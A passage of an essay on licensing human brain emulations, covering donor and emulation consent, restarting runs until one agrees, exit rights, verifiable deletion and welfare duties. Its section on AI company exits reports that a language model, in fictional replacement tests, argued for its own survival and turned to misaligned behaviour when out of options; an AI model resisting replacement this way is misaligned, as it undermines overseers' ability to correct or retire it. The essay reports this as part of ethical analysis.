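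Treating silence as approval would be dangerous for emulations. An 18-year-old who keeps a car bought as a minor could have returned it to the dealer, but an emulation may have no way to stop running without the holder's help, so its continued running does not show approval.

### Can approval justify what has already happened?

The philosopher Eric Chwang thinks it can. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), he argues that all consent rests on an attitude of not minding, by which a person gives up the right to demand compensation or press charges. People can take that attitude before or after an act, and he sees no reason why only consent given beforehand should count.

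Being glad of an outcome is different from not minding how it came about. In one of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of how things turned out and still demand payment for the bag. Similarly, an emulation might be glad to exist and still object that the company deceived the donor. So an assessor who asks "Are you glad to be here?" won't learn whether the emulation minds how it was created.

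In the 1970s, the philosophers Rosemary Carter and Gerald Dworkin used people's later consent to justify overriding them for their own good. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argued against them that approval after the event does not work as consent. The right to refuse medical treatment protects patients only if doctors must get consent before they act. If later approval were enough, anyone could go ahead and hope for it. Gunderson borrows the example of a theft, which remains a theft even if the owner later approves of it, and considers such approval closer to forgiveness.

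Gunderson's argument counts less against emulations than it first appears to. He also holds that future people can neither give nor withhold consent, so their lack of consent is not in itself a reason against creating them. He rejects guesses about what future generations would agree to, because nobody knows their values, but accepts such guesses for a once-competent patient whose values are known. An emulation is closer to that patient, since an accurate one starts with the donor's values, which the donor can describe to an assessor before the scan.

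Two other cases show that correctly predicting someone's later approval is not always enough to make an act permissible. In an example from Dougherty (2014), Bethany tells a man he may cross her lawn, then withdraws permission because she wrongly believes he took her garden gnome. He can prove who did, so he knows she will later say it would have been fine to cross, but crossing would still be wrong. *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (Sun 2025) describes a surgeon who repairs a patient's broken nose and adds cosmetic work that the patient has clearly refused. The surgeon correctly predicts that the patient will love the result, but has still wronged him. Sun adds that if the patient wakes up angry and only stops minding years later, Chwang's account implies that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which she finds implausible.

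Bethany and the patient both refused beforehand. Nobody can ask an emulation before it runs, and its donor said yes, so these cases do not show that a first run is wrong. But if the emulation says no, a holder who starts a new run expecting that one to approve is in much the same position as the surgeon.

The dispute over later approval matters less for licensing than it seems. Even if later approval never made the creation permissible, the emulation could still decide whether to press its claims against the licence holder and whether to continue running. The case for permitting the creation has to rest on other grounds, chiefly the donor's consent and good evidence that the emulation will have a decent life.

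### A procedure for asking

The steps of this procedure are based on analogies with emergency research and the law on capacity, except for regular renewal by an independent person, which comes from Rothblatt.

The assessor should not ask for approval in the first minutes. In the Swiss trial, only 8 of the 132 patients who recovered the ability to decide did so within the first four days. An emulation might be lucid sooner, but it would still be taking in the news that it is an emulation and that the donor is dead. The licence could require a settling-in period of seven days, with a single run, no work and a speed factor of 1. The speed limit means that time passes at the same rate for the emulation as for the people it depends on. At a speed factor of 50, it would experience a two-day wait for an assessor as 100 days.

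An emulation should be able to object from the first minute. Sun argues for a high standard for giving consent and a low one for revoking it, because mistakenly acting on someone who hasn't agreed violates them, while mistakenly holding back usually doesn't. If an emulation objects, the license holder must stop testing it and making demands of it, rather than switch it off, which could be the worst thing anyone does to it.

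Some donors will want to overrule their emulations in advance. A donor might say, "It will panic at first. Ignore it for a week." Sun discusses a similar real case, in which a woman on a canyon swing had told her boyfriend to push her off the cliff if she could not jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her, and she was glad afterwards. Sun holds that he wronged her, because people cannot know enough about how they will feel to give up the right to change their minds. Sun limits this argument to consent over one's body, but it extends naturally to an emulation that feels and moves a simulated body.

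Sun also accepts that a family may be right to commit a suicidal relative to hospital, even though the relative begs them not to, and that the family will have reason to feel something like guilt. By analogy, an assessor could keep a panicking emulation running for a few hours while someone it trusts talks to it. The licence should cap this time in advance, and the assessor should record the decision as an override rather than consent.

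The assessor should work for the licensing body and should not be the person who passed the donor, since a refusal might look like a criticism of the earlier decision. The emulation should also be able to choose an adviser, such as the person whom the donor named before the scan. Before the assessor asks anything, the emulation needs to know:

- that it is an emulation, what the date is, and what happened to the donor
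- what the donor signed, with the recordings of the donor's interviews
- who the holder is, what work the holder wants and who will profit from it
- how many other runs have started from the same scan, and what each of them answered
- what will happen after a yes, a no or no answer

The answers of other runs may sway an emulation, so a regulator might prefer to withhold them until the emulation has given its own. But if nine earlier runs had refused, most people would consider that the most important fact to tell the emulation, and an approval given without it would be poorly informed.

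The assessor should ask the emulation separately whether it minds having been created and whether it wants to keep running, because a person can regret having been born and still not want to die.

| Does it mind having been created? | Does it want to continue? | Result under the licence |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The run continues, and the assessor asks again later |
| No | No | The holder pauses or ends the run, as the emulation chooses |
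| Yes | Yes | The run continues, but the holder may not use it for work or start another from the same scan |
| Yes | No | The holder pauses or ends the run, as the emulation chooses, and may not start another |

What the holder owes an emulation that refuses is a large, separate question. Agreement to do any particular work is also separate, because an emulation may approve of its creation but dislike the job.

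To test competence, the assessor can look for the same four abilities as in a donor. The assessor can easily check whether the emulation retains the information by returning on three separate days, with no restart in between. The assessor should finish this test and file the result before asking for approval. Otherwise, if the emulation refuses, the holder could argue that it must be flawed because the donor was so keen. An emulation that reverses the donor's decision for clear reasons is behaving as a competent person does.

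If the emulation doesn't answer, the licence should treat that as a refusal to ratify. The Swiss trial did the opposite for some patients. Its ethics commission let the team keep a patient's data if the representative did not respond after three attempts to inform them and three to collect a signature, because the trial carried minimal risk. In all, the team kept the data of 134 of its 368 analysed patients (36.4%) without anyone's consent, mostly because the patient had died early or doctors had withdrawn life support. An emulation's silence might mean indecision, damage or a disconnected microphone, which the holder controls. The assessor should investigate, and until the emulation answers, the holder should keep it comfortable and give it no work.

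Rothblatt's call for regular renewal raises a practical problem, because the intervals should follow the time the emulation experiences. At a speed factor of 50, a yearly interview would be due about every seven calendar days. Ines's 100 runs, each at 10 times normal speed, would together need 1,000 yearly interviews in each calendar year, almost as many as the Human Tissue Authority's entire caseload of living donors. A regulator could not safely replace the interviews with a tick-box form, but it could charge holders their full cost, which would discourage large numbers of fast runs.

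### Why a yes may mean little

Donors who pass the checks will mostly be eager, and an accurate copy of an eager person will probably be eager on its first day. Its approval might then only repeat the donor's consent. But the emulation soon learns what it is like to be an emulation, which the donor could not know. Sun makes a similar point with a dress. A woman who has tried it on knows all about the dress, but she cannot promise to wear it unaltered in a year, because she does not know how she will have changed. The emulation's tenth interview would therefore be better evidence than its first.

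Chwang's account of illegitimate approval also supports accepting the emulation's approval. He holds that brainwashing invalidates consent because it bypasses a person's rational processes. He admits that upbringing is a harder case, since children acquire their parents' values without a chance to object. The emulation's enthusiasm came from the donor's ordinary life, and the emulation can still reason about it. This argument is weaker if the holder chose the donor for a trusting temperament, because the holder has then selected for approval, even without bypassing anyone's reason.

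The emulation also depends on the people who want its approval. The Swiss patients answered after their recordings were over, so they could refuse without losing anything. An emulation might fear being switched off if it refuses, and an independent assessor cannot remove that fear while the holder controls the hardware. The best remedy is a binding guarantee, funded before the first run, that the emulation will be kept running whatever it answers. An emulation that doubts the guarantee may still say yes out of fear, so the assessor could ask what it thinks would happen if it refused.

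Holders could also engineer approval directly. Bostrom and Shulman want digital minds to be likely to approve of their creation, but they also advise against making minds whose lives will probably be miserable, whether or not those minds would approve, particularly because a designer could engineer their consent to misery. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious space probe built to be happy to die flying into the sun for science. They argue that designers should give such a mind a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to reject the values they gave it.

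Although an emulation copies a person instead of following a design, a company could still engineer its approval, because the donor's recordings would leave many of the model's parameters undetermined. The company could try several settings and keep the one that produces the most agreeable emulation, without making a change that an expert could identify as tampering. To prevent this, the licence could require the modellers to fix and register their method for choosing the settings before the first run. It could also forbid later adjustments aimed at the emulation's attitude to its holder or its work. Chwang holds that an opinion from before brainwashing counts for more than one from after it, and a regulator could apply the same principle by giving priority to the answer of an unedited run.

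Even with these measures, ratification would not be sufficient on its own. Bostrom and Shulman's warning about miserable minds means that a miserable emulation still needs the regulator's protection even if it approves of its creation. An emulation's refusal to ratify should therefore be enough to end an arrangement that passes every other test, but its approval should never make up for failing one.

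### Asking until the answer is yes

A holder with saved states can get approval without persuading or editing anyone. If the emulation refuses, the holder can end the run, restart from the scan and ask again. The new run has no memory of the refusal. Repeating everything exactly might produce the same answer, so the holder varies the conditions, for example by choosing another time of day, a different interviewer or a view of the sea.

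Suppose that each varied restart has an independent 30% chance of producing a yes. The chance that ten restarts all produce a no is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so the holder has a 97% chance of getting at least one yes. If the holder keeps restarting until it gets a yes, it will get an average of 2.3 refusals first (0.7 divided by 0.3). Even an emulation that almost always refuses will eventually say yes if it is restarted enough times. With a 5% chance per restart, 50 restarts would probably be enough, and a holder that continued until the first yes would get an average of 19 refusals before it.

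| Number of restarts | Chance of at least one yes, if each has a 30% chance | Chance of at least one yes, if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

The weakest assumption here is that each restart's answer is independent of the others. If 30% meant that three emulations in ten would always say yes and the other seven would always say no, ten restarts would be no more likely to produce a yes than one. Real emulations would probably lean toward one answer, but mood and wording could change it. A holder who learned from each refusal might have a better chance of getting a yes than the table suggests.

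If the holder can keep asking until the emulation says yes, that yes is almost no evidence of willingness. Suppose half of all emulations are willing and say yes 90% of the time, while the other half are reluctant and say yes 30% of the time. If each emulation is asked once, 75% of those that say yes are willing. If the holder may ask up to ten times and report only the yes, the figure drops to 51%, barely above the 50% the regulator would have assumed without asking.

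The emulation that finally approves would be sincere and competent, and it would truthfully say that nobody had pressured it. Chwang's test for brainwashing would not catch the abuse, because each run reasons normally. His discussion of people who change their minds would not settle it either, because no run has changed its mind. Two or three earlier runs have each refused once, and the holder has ended or stored them. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that each run adds its own experience, the runs that refused also bore the burden of the search for one that agreed.

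### A rule that the first answer binds

The simplest defence is to count only the first answer and log it with the regulator before the holder learns it. If only one attempt is allowed, a 30% chance of a yes stays at 30%. The regulator should write the script and choose the interview conditions, because otherwise the holder could practise on earlier donors' emulations until it found the most persuasive setting.

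The rule should make a no more binding than a yes. A yes should last only until the next interview or objection. If a first yes were permanently binding, it would become the irrevocable consent that Sun rejects, given by someone a week into a new kind of existence. A no should stop the holder from restarting the scan to ask again. The emulation could still change its mind, but only if the same run continues with its memory intact and the emulation itself asks the assessor to reopen the question.

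The word "first" also needs a definition, because an early run may be too damaged to give a meaningful answer. Counting a confused refusal from such a run could destroy the donor's chance of survival over a single faulty start, but ignoring it would give the holder a reason to call every refusal a fault. Filing the competence result before asking the emulation whether it approves reduces that risk. Only a run that has passed can give a binding answer, and the holder cannot then cite that answer as evidence of a fault. Restarts to repair faults would need their own limits.

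Donors who see emulation as survival may find the rule harsh. A donor whose emulation would approve nine times out of ten has a 10% chance of losing that survival, perhaps only because the emulation had a bad week. Before the scan, such a donor might ask for a second attempt if the first run refuses. Assuming again that the runs' answers are independent, this would cut the 10% to 1%, but it would also raise the chance that a reluctant emulation approves at least once from 30% to 51%. A regulator that allowed second attempts should leave the decision to the person the donor named, not to the holder, and should require a long delay and full disclosure to the second run. The run that refused would also need to be safe, or the second attempt would amount to replacing someone for refusing.

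A log of first answers works only if it records every start. A holder with a private copy of the scan could run it secretly, find the conditions that lead the emulation to say yes, and then invite the assessor to what looks like the first run. The emulation could not reveal this because it would not remember the earlier runs.

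## What must an emulation be offered if it refuses or wants to leave?

Suppose the company that holds Ines's emulation has behaved well so far. It started one run, which approved of its own creation and has spent a year translating technical manuals. One morning the emulation refuses to translate a contract because the buyer is an arms dealer. By the afternoon it wants to work for somebody else. A month later, no new holder has been found, and it no longer wants to run at all. A licence would have to specify in advance what the company owes the emulation at each of these points.

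An exit option could mean any of four things, and each needs different machinery.

| Exit | What it takes | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | A record of the refusal, and no restart from a state saved before it | The holder, by punishing the refusal or going back to an earlier saved state |
| Moving to another holder | Copying the saved state and the model's software to compatible machines, then deleting the old holder's files | The old holder, the owner of the software, or every possible new holder, by declining |
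| Pausing | Stopping the run, storing its saved state, and fixing a date or event for the restart | The holder, by refusing to stop or by never restarting |
| Ending | Stopping the run and deleting every state saved from it | Anyone who keeps a copy, or a regulator that forbids deletion |

Refusal is the easiest exit to provide, but also the easiest to undo, because the company can restore the emulation to its state a minute before the request, describe the client differently and ask again. In the same way, it could restart an emulation until one run ratified its creation. The licence would therefore have to forbid any restart that erases a refusal.

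An emulation could move to a new host quickly, but the brain scan it was built from would probably stay behind. Sending the estimated 2 zettabytes of a human scan over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 5,000 years. The files needed to run the emulation would be much smaller. If the model stores ten bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses, the total is a million gigabytes, which the same link could carry in under a day. The old holder could build another emulation from the scan, so the move would be complete only if an independent custodian took charge of the scan.

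Ending a run does not delete the scan it started from. The run has a strong claim to have its own saved states deleted, because they contain its memories. Its claim to have the scan deleted is weaker, because other runs may have started from the same scan and may regard it as their only backup. A licence could let each run order the deletion of its own saved states, but require every surviving run to agree before anyone deletes the scan.

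### A volunteer can go home

Research ethics has guaranteed a right to leave since 1947, when the judges at the trial of Nazi doctors set out *The Nuremberg Code*. Article 9 leaves subjects "at liberty to bring the experiment to an end" once they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki lets participants withdraw at any time, whatever their state, and forbids researchers to retaliate.

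Both documents assume that the volunteer has a life outside the laboratory. Someone who leaves a drug trial still has a body, a bed and perhaps a family doctor with no stake in the research, none of which the researchers supplied or can take away. An emulation depends on its holder for its body, room, company and ability to keep thinking. If it withdrew and the holder ended its involvement, as a hospital would, the emulation would stop running.

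Article 10 obliges the scientist in charge to end the experiment if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. If running the emulation is itself the experiment, ending it could cause the death the article is meant to prevent. The licence would have to separate the study from the run, so that either side could end the study while the emulation went on living. The ban on retaliation would also have to cover cutting the power to an emulation that withdraws. Researchers can stop feeding a volunteer who has gone home without penalising him, but cutting an emulation's power is the most severe penalty a licence holder could impose.

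In the IEET essay, Rothblatt expected the authorities that approve an experiment to ask what would happen to the mindclone afterwards. Researchers would have to either bring things to a close "gracefully" or give it a suitable virtual life from then on. A regulator could make this a condition by requiring the licensee to show, before the first run, where an emulation that refuses would live, on whose machines, and who would keep it company. Rothblatt did not define "gracefully", so a licensee might claim that a quiet deletion qualifies. The condition should rule out deletion unless the emulation asks for it.

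Researchers would use her "sleep-mode" when their test equipment showed a serious problem, so it is more like an anaesthetic than an exit. It would become an exit only if the mindclone could ask for it.

Shipping is a closer precedent than medicine. International labour rules generally require a shipowner to pay a sailor's passage home when the contract ends, because the sailor is in a foreign port only because of the job. An emulation has no home to return to, so the licence holder would have to prepare a place for it before creating it.

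### The parachute in *Permutation City*

The most detailed depiction of a failed exit is in a novel, *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), set in the 2040s, when rich people have their brains scanned and run as software "Copies". In the prologue, Paul Durham, a healthy man, wakes as a Copy of himself and wants to leave almost at once. The scan did not harm the original Durham, who is watching from outside. Four earlier Copies of him ended themselves within fifteen minutes of subjective time.

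The Copy finds the emergency function several menus down, confirms its choice and straps on a simulated parachute. The release lever comes off in its hand when it pulls. The pack contains a note from the man it was copied from, who has paid a programmer to disable the exit because he wants the experiment to succeed this time.

In Egan's fictional world, 98% of Copies are of the very old or terminally ill, and 15% of these decide, usually within hours, that they cannot live as software. Every Copy of a young, healthy person has left. These invented numbers cannot serve as a forecast, but the contrast is believable because a healthy original is still living the life that the Copy remembers, whereas a dying original's life offers nothing better. Emulations made by a destructive scan would be more like the Copies of the dying, since no original would remain.

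The story is a useful thought experiment because technical software standards required the Copy to have an exit, even though the Copy had no rights of its own. The original controlled the machines that ran the exit and had also cut the Copy's line to the outside world, so nobody could learn that the exit had failed. An emulation's exit request would have to reach someone other than the holder, and that person would need the power to go and check on the emulation if the line went dead.

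The saboteur is the donor himself. The Copy reflects that he could never have done this to anyone else. The original did it to a Copy because its future was no longer his, and he told himself it was self-control. He could defend himself with Rothblatt's view that original and copy are one person. A licence should not let donors waive their emulations' right to exit, either before the scan or, if a harmless scanning method ever appears, after it.

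The earlier Copies were able to end their own runs, but they gained little by it because they could not delete the files from which Durham started new ones. He had re-run them hundreds of times, altering their surroundings in search of some distraction that would make them want to stay.

Supporters of waiting periods could fairly cite one scene in the story. After the lever fails, the Copy takes a shower, eats breakfast, walks outside and feels the sun on his skin. By the end of the walk he no longer knows whether he wants to leave. He even considers having himself suspended until faster computers let people visit him easily. If the lever had worked, he would have been gone before he had any of these thoughts. But he is a prisoner, so it is hard to tell whether he is changing his mind or becoming resigned.

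### How an exit becomes a threat

An employer can usually lawfully threaten to dismiss a worker who refuses a task, but a holder who threatens to switch off an emulation for refusing is making a death threat, or something close to one, and any agreement it produces is worthless. This is true even if the licence describes switching off as a right of the emulation. Using one exit must therefore not trigger another. For example, an emulation that refuses the arms contract should keep the same room, friends and speed factor.

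A holder can also apply pressure more subtly, by pausing emulations that refuse. Suppose a holder has 100 runs, and each month one in ten of those still running refuses some task. If the holder pauses every run that refuses, about 28 are still running after a year. The holder can then replace the paused runs with copies of those 28. An outsider who interviewed the workforce would find 100 emulations that had never refused anything, and might take this as evidence of good treatment. The paused runs would feel no pain and could not file complaints. This could produce Bostrom and Shulman's exploited class of compliant copies even if no one had chosen a compliant donor.

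Licence holders would also have a financial reason to favour deletion, because an emulation that refuses all work still costs them electricity and hardware for as long as it runs. A company could encourage deletion without breaking any rule, by letting the emulation's surroundings grow dull, allowing visits to lapse and mentioning the option often. The licence could weaken this incentive by putting the money for an emulation's care where the holder could not recover it after a deletion. It could also forbid the holder's staff to raise deletion first, as Victoria, in Australia, forbade health workers to raise assisted dying first when it legalised the practice in 2017.

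Even a genuine right to leave can worsen conditions for emulations that stay, because the holder can answer every complaint by saying that the emulation is free to go. That answer has some force if another holder is ready to take the emulation. If the only alternative is a pause or deletion, the emulation's decision to stay is very weak evidence that its conditions are acceptable.

### Whether a stored emulation survives

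Most people would say that deleting a conscious emulation with no backup kills it. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always stops experience and identity irreversibly. An emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup, which he called a partial death that does "not seem as bad". On this view, an emulation whose run ends on Friday loses four days if someone restarts it from Monday's backup, and its whole life if nobody ever does.

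*Model weight preservation*, an essay on a related question, gives reasons to doubt that storage amounts to survival. The essayist compares keeping a language model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves, to keeping a dead man's DNA. Someone might one day use the DNA to create flourishing people with his genes, but he would not be one of them, and their happiness would not make up for his suffering. The essayist admits that weights, unlike DNA, encode a model's psychology, but holds that this makes no difference, because a perfect duplicate of the man in a distant galaxy would share his psychology and its good health would not keep him alive.

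The argument is weaker against emulations because a saved state comes directly from the emulation and holds its latest memories, whereas a distant duplicate has no connection with the man. The essayist considers the view that a mind persists through any entity that it causes to share most of its psychology, which would include a restarted emulation.

On a stricter view, a mind survives only as long as the particular hardware that runs it. Moving an emulation to another holder's machines would then kill it and create a replacement. The same view implies that the donor died in the scan, so an emulation that believes it survived the move from brain to computer has little reason to fear a move between computers. If it instead believes it is a new person who began on its current hardware, it might reasonably ask for that hardware to move with it.

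The essay also bears on cases with many runs, since copies made from one original form separate lines and preserving one does nothing for the others. If Ines's 100 runs each work for a calendar year at a speed factor of 10, each has ten years of memories that the rest do not share. A company that saves one run and deletes the other 99 cannot claim that nobody died on the grounds that "Ines" is safe in storage.

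According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, thieves might copy and bootleg digital minds. An emulation might rationally prefer deletion to long storage, because a stolen copy could be run by someone without a licence. In the talk that the article covers, Sandberg asked when people should shut down an emulation, and whether they should store it indefinitely instead. The article's writer offers a list of rights that includes a right not to be shut down against one's will, but no right to be shut down on request, unless a general right of "self-determination" covers it.

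### Fifteen days on two clocks

A request for assisted death is the nearest human equivalent of an emulation's request for deletion, and many assisted-dying laws require a delay. Oregon's law, in force since 1997, requires two spoken requests at least 15 days apart, a written request, and a second doctor's confirmation that the patient is dying, capable and acting voluntarily. Doctors may shorten the wait for patients who would probably die during it. Canada requires at least 90 days of assessment when a person's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. Dutch law sets no fixed period but requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement.

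Copying Oregon's 15 days into an emulation licence would produce absurd results, because the emulation's clock and the calendar can run at different rates.

| Speed factor | Experience during 15 calendar days | Calendar time for 15 days of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (paused) | None | Never |
| 1/17, as in Egan's novel | About 21 hours | 255 days |
| 1 | 15 days | 15 days |
| 50 | About 2 years | About 7 hours |
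| 1,000 | About 41 years | About 22 minutes |

At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation that asked to end because it was miserable would have to endure another 41 years before a 15-day wait was over and anyone could grant the request. Canada's 90 days would become 246 years. Measuring the wait in the emulation's own time would be no better, because 15 days would pass in 22 minutes, too little time for an assessor to arrive, a friend to hear about the request or an engineer to look for a fault.

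A waiting period gives the person's mood time to change, which requires experienced time, and gives other people time to help or to notice pressure, which requires calendar time. Only a speed factor near 1 provides enough of both without excess of either. The licence could therefore require that a fast emulation be slowed to a speed factor of 1 as soon as it asks to die, and that the 15 days be counted from then. Sandberg has asked whether emulations have a right to live in real time so that they can interact with the rest of society. The case for such a right is perhaps strongest when an emulation asks to die.

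However, slowing down could separate the emulation from its friends. If they keep running at 1,000 times human speed, they will live through 41 years while it waits, and if it changes its mind, it will return to people who have long been used to its absence. The holder could slow the friends too, if they agree. A lower maximum speed in the original licence would avoid this choice.

A pause ends an emulation's suffering at once and keeps the decision open, but it can't replace the waiting period because a paused emulation has no time to reconsider. An emulation stored in despair and restarted ten years later will wake in the same despair, as though it had made its request a moment ago. A pause helps only if something outside changes in the meantime, such as a repair to the model, a new holder or the arrival of a relative. If the trouble is grief, or the first shock of waking in a computer,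 only further experience can relieve it.

The two methods could work together. If an emulation asked to end its run, the holder would immediately stop all work and experiments, slow the run to a speed factor of 1, and give the emulation whatever company and pain relief it wanted. If it found even this unbearable, it could pause at once and wake for short interviews after engineers had tried a remedy. Three one-hour interviews would be a poor substitute for 15 days of reflection, but kinder than keeping someone in agony to satisfy a rule.

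Some regulators might reject any waiting period. In England a competent adult may refuse life-sustaining treatment for any reason, and doctors must respect the refusal without imposing a fixed waiting period. An emulation also depends on machines that other people run. If asking them to stop is like refusing a ventilator, the holder should stop the emulation when it asks. The comparison supports an immediate right to pause. It gives less support to immediate deletion, because the holder can stop the emulation at once and erase its saved state later.

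Assisted-dying laws also limit who qualifies. Oregon accepts only adults whom doctors expect to die within six months, which would exclude every emulation, since software does not age. A person who fails this test will still die eventually, but an emulation with a willing holder and a steady supply of electricity might not, so a regulator that refused its request would be forcing it to run for as long as the machines lasted. A better test than illness would be whether the emulation is competent and its wish stays the same throughout the waiting period.

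Other safeguards are easier to apply to emulations. In Oregon, at least one of the two witnesses to the written request must not stand to inherit from the patient or work for the institution providing care. The equivalent witness for an emulation would have no tie to the holder. The doctor must also tell the patient about alternatives such as hospice care and pain control. For an emulation, these would include the other three exits, each of which would have to be actually available. Patients take the drug themselves, and the state's annual reports show that about a third of those who receive a prescription never do. An emulation should likewise perform the last step itself and be free to put it off indefinitely.

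### Nobody can check their own deletion

Durham's Copy discovered that its exit was fake because the lever broke. A more convincing fake would have shown a confirmation message, faded to black and kept the file. An emulation sees only what its holder's computers show it, so it cannot inspect the disks that store its saved states, and it cannot check anything after it has ended. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the emulation could not work out from its own memory how many copies exist.

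The emulation might ask a trusted friend to check, but the friend's voice also arrives through the holder's equipment. Suppose that before the scan, Ines and her sister agreed on a question whose answer only the two of them knew. The emulation must also know the answer to judge the sister's reply. The holder could therefore start a secret run, pose as the sister, get the answer and use it to deceive another run of the emulation.

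Independent experts could do better, though they could never prove that no copy exists anywhere. Encryption, a standard data security method, would help most. The holder would store every saved state only in encrypted form. Five separate custodians would each hold one part of the key, and any three parts would be enough to rebuild it. When the emulation ended, three custodians would destroy their parts. The remaining two parts could not rebuild the key, so every encrypted copy would become useless, including backups the holder had forgotten about. The same arrangement would protect a pause, because any three custodians could restart the emulation even if the holder had gone bankrupt.

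This scheme has two weaknesses. First, an accident that destroyed three parts of the key would kill a paused emulation that wanted to return. Second, the computer must unscramble the emulation to run it, and a dishonest holder could copy it at that moment. Destroying the key would not affect that copy. Custodians could certify that they had destroyed their parts and that the logs showed no other copies, but this would be good evidence rather than proof.

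A secret copy restarted from the final saved state would be the best witness against the holder, because it would remember asking to end. If it managed to contact anyone, they could check a register of ended emulations and see that the holder had lied. The licence could increase the holder's risk of being caught by rewarding employees who reported such a run.

An emulation that distrusts its holder would do better to move to an independent custodian before seeking deletion. If it asked the holder to delete it, a dishonest company might keep a copy, and nobody would be left to complain. After a move, the emulation could press for an investigation of its old holder and end its run later if it still wished to. Moving would not remove hidden copies, but the emulation would still be running and would have a strong reason to look for them.

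### Exits that an AI company has already built

No one has built a way for an emulation to leave, but the AI company Anthropic has built limited ways for its language models to do so. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that two versions of its chatbot, Claude, could end conversations with persistently abusive users. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and described the feature as an easy precaution. In tests before release, one of the two models showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. It tended to end simulated conversations of this kind when testers let it.

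Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. It must not do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harm. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message in the ended one and continue from there. This may be a reasonable compromise for a chatbot, because people would otherwise lose long and valuable conversations. But an emulation with the same arrangement would face the full rewinding problem, since the other party could return to a point before the refusal and try again.

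In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. It also said that staff would interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic did both.

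Anthropic gave a safety reason as well as a welfare one. In fictional tests where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, it argued for its own survival, mostly by ethical means, but turned to what the company called "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other option. Claude is a language model and may feel nothing, but a human mind with no lawful way out could be expected to try to escape unlawfully. Making the exits work is therefore also in the holder's interest.

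Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept it available to paying users and, by request, to programmers. In its interviews, the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections outside conversations with users, so the company gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Staff review the essays and can veto them, but said they would rarely do so and would not edit them. Anthropic made no similar commitment for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. It also cautioned that a model's interview answers may depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company.

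Measured against an emulation licence, Anthropic has offered its AI models a limited way to refuse and something like a pause. Its published commitments include no way for a model to move to another company or have its weights deleted, and the company decides whether and when a retired model runs again. A promise that lasts only as long as the company would be too weak for a paused emulation, because the licence holder might fail after five years with thousands of saved emulations on its disks. Custodians who held parts of the key could still restart them, but only if somebody had paid for the machines to run them.

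## What standard of life can a licence guarantee?

The conditions described so far would allow a custodian who restarted a paused emulation to run it in a silent, empty room. *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's announcement of Sandberg's paper, lists among his questions how anyone could guarantee emulations a good "quality of life". Bostrom and Shulman want rules against creating minds without adequately good lives. They add that a life can fall short because others treat the mind badly or because of how the mind is made. A welfare standard can deal with treatment, but it does little for a mind that would be miserable in any surroundings because of how it was made.

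British law on laboratory animals offers part of a model for emulation licences. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes how the law requires a licence for every project on living vertebrates or cephalopods, for each researcher and technician, and for the establishment, which must also have a body that reviews animal welfare. An emulation licence could likewise cover the particular emulation, the staff who deal with it and the site that houses the machines. But applicants for an animal project also weigh harms against benefits, so a regulator may accept some suffering for valuable results. Sandberg told Live Science that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human, and no ethics committee should let researchers hurt an unwilling person to get good data.

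### What the holder would owe

Nobody appears to have drafted a full welfare standard for human emulations. Sandberg named most of the dangers, and six duties on the licence holder would address them. These duties are worded partly by analogy with prisons and medicine.

An emulation needs a body it can bear to live in. A brain builds its model of the world from the senses, as Gizmodo's report on a talk by Sandberg points out, so an emulated brain without a body and surroundings would not function properly. At McGill University in the 1950s, psychologists paid students to lie in a bare cubicle wearing goggles and padded cuffs. Most gave up within a few days, and some hallucinated.

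A simulated body must also supply signals that its owner never notices, including hormones, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They report that most models still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons respond. An emulation with perfect eyesight but without these signals might never feel rested. The licence could require that the emulation can breathe without effort, sleep, eat, move about and keep warm. Its surroundings should also change enough to hold its interest, since Sandberg warned that virtual worlds might be too boring.

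Sandberg's ideas about pain relief concern animals, and include giving emulated mice virtual painkillers or building them without pain systems. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he says that virtual painkillers might work far better than real ones because the programmer can leave out the signals. An emulated person should control their own pain relief. Blocking the signal from a simulated knee before it reaches the brain leaves the mind as it was, and a simulated injury does no lasting damage, so the emulation would have little reason to put up with the pain. Pain that starts inside the brain, as it can after a stroke, is harder to treat. A simulated dose of morphine would do nothing in a model that lacks the receptors on which morphine acts, so an applicant should have to state before the first run which kinds of pain it can relieve and how. As the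 Ars Technica writer notes, pain is not the only source of suffering. For grief or dread, the licence holder would owe the emulation what a patient gets, including company, time and any treatment it agrees to.

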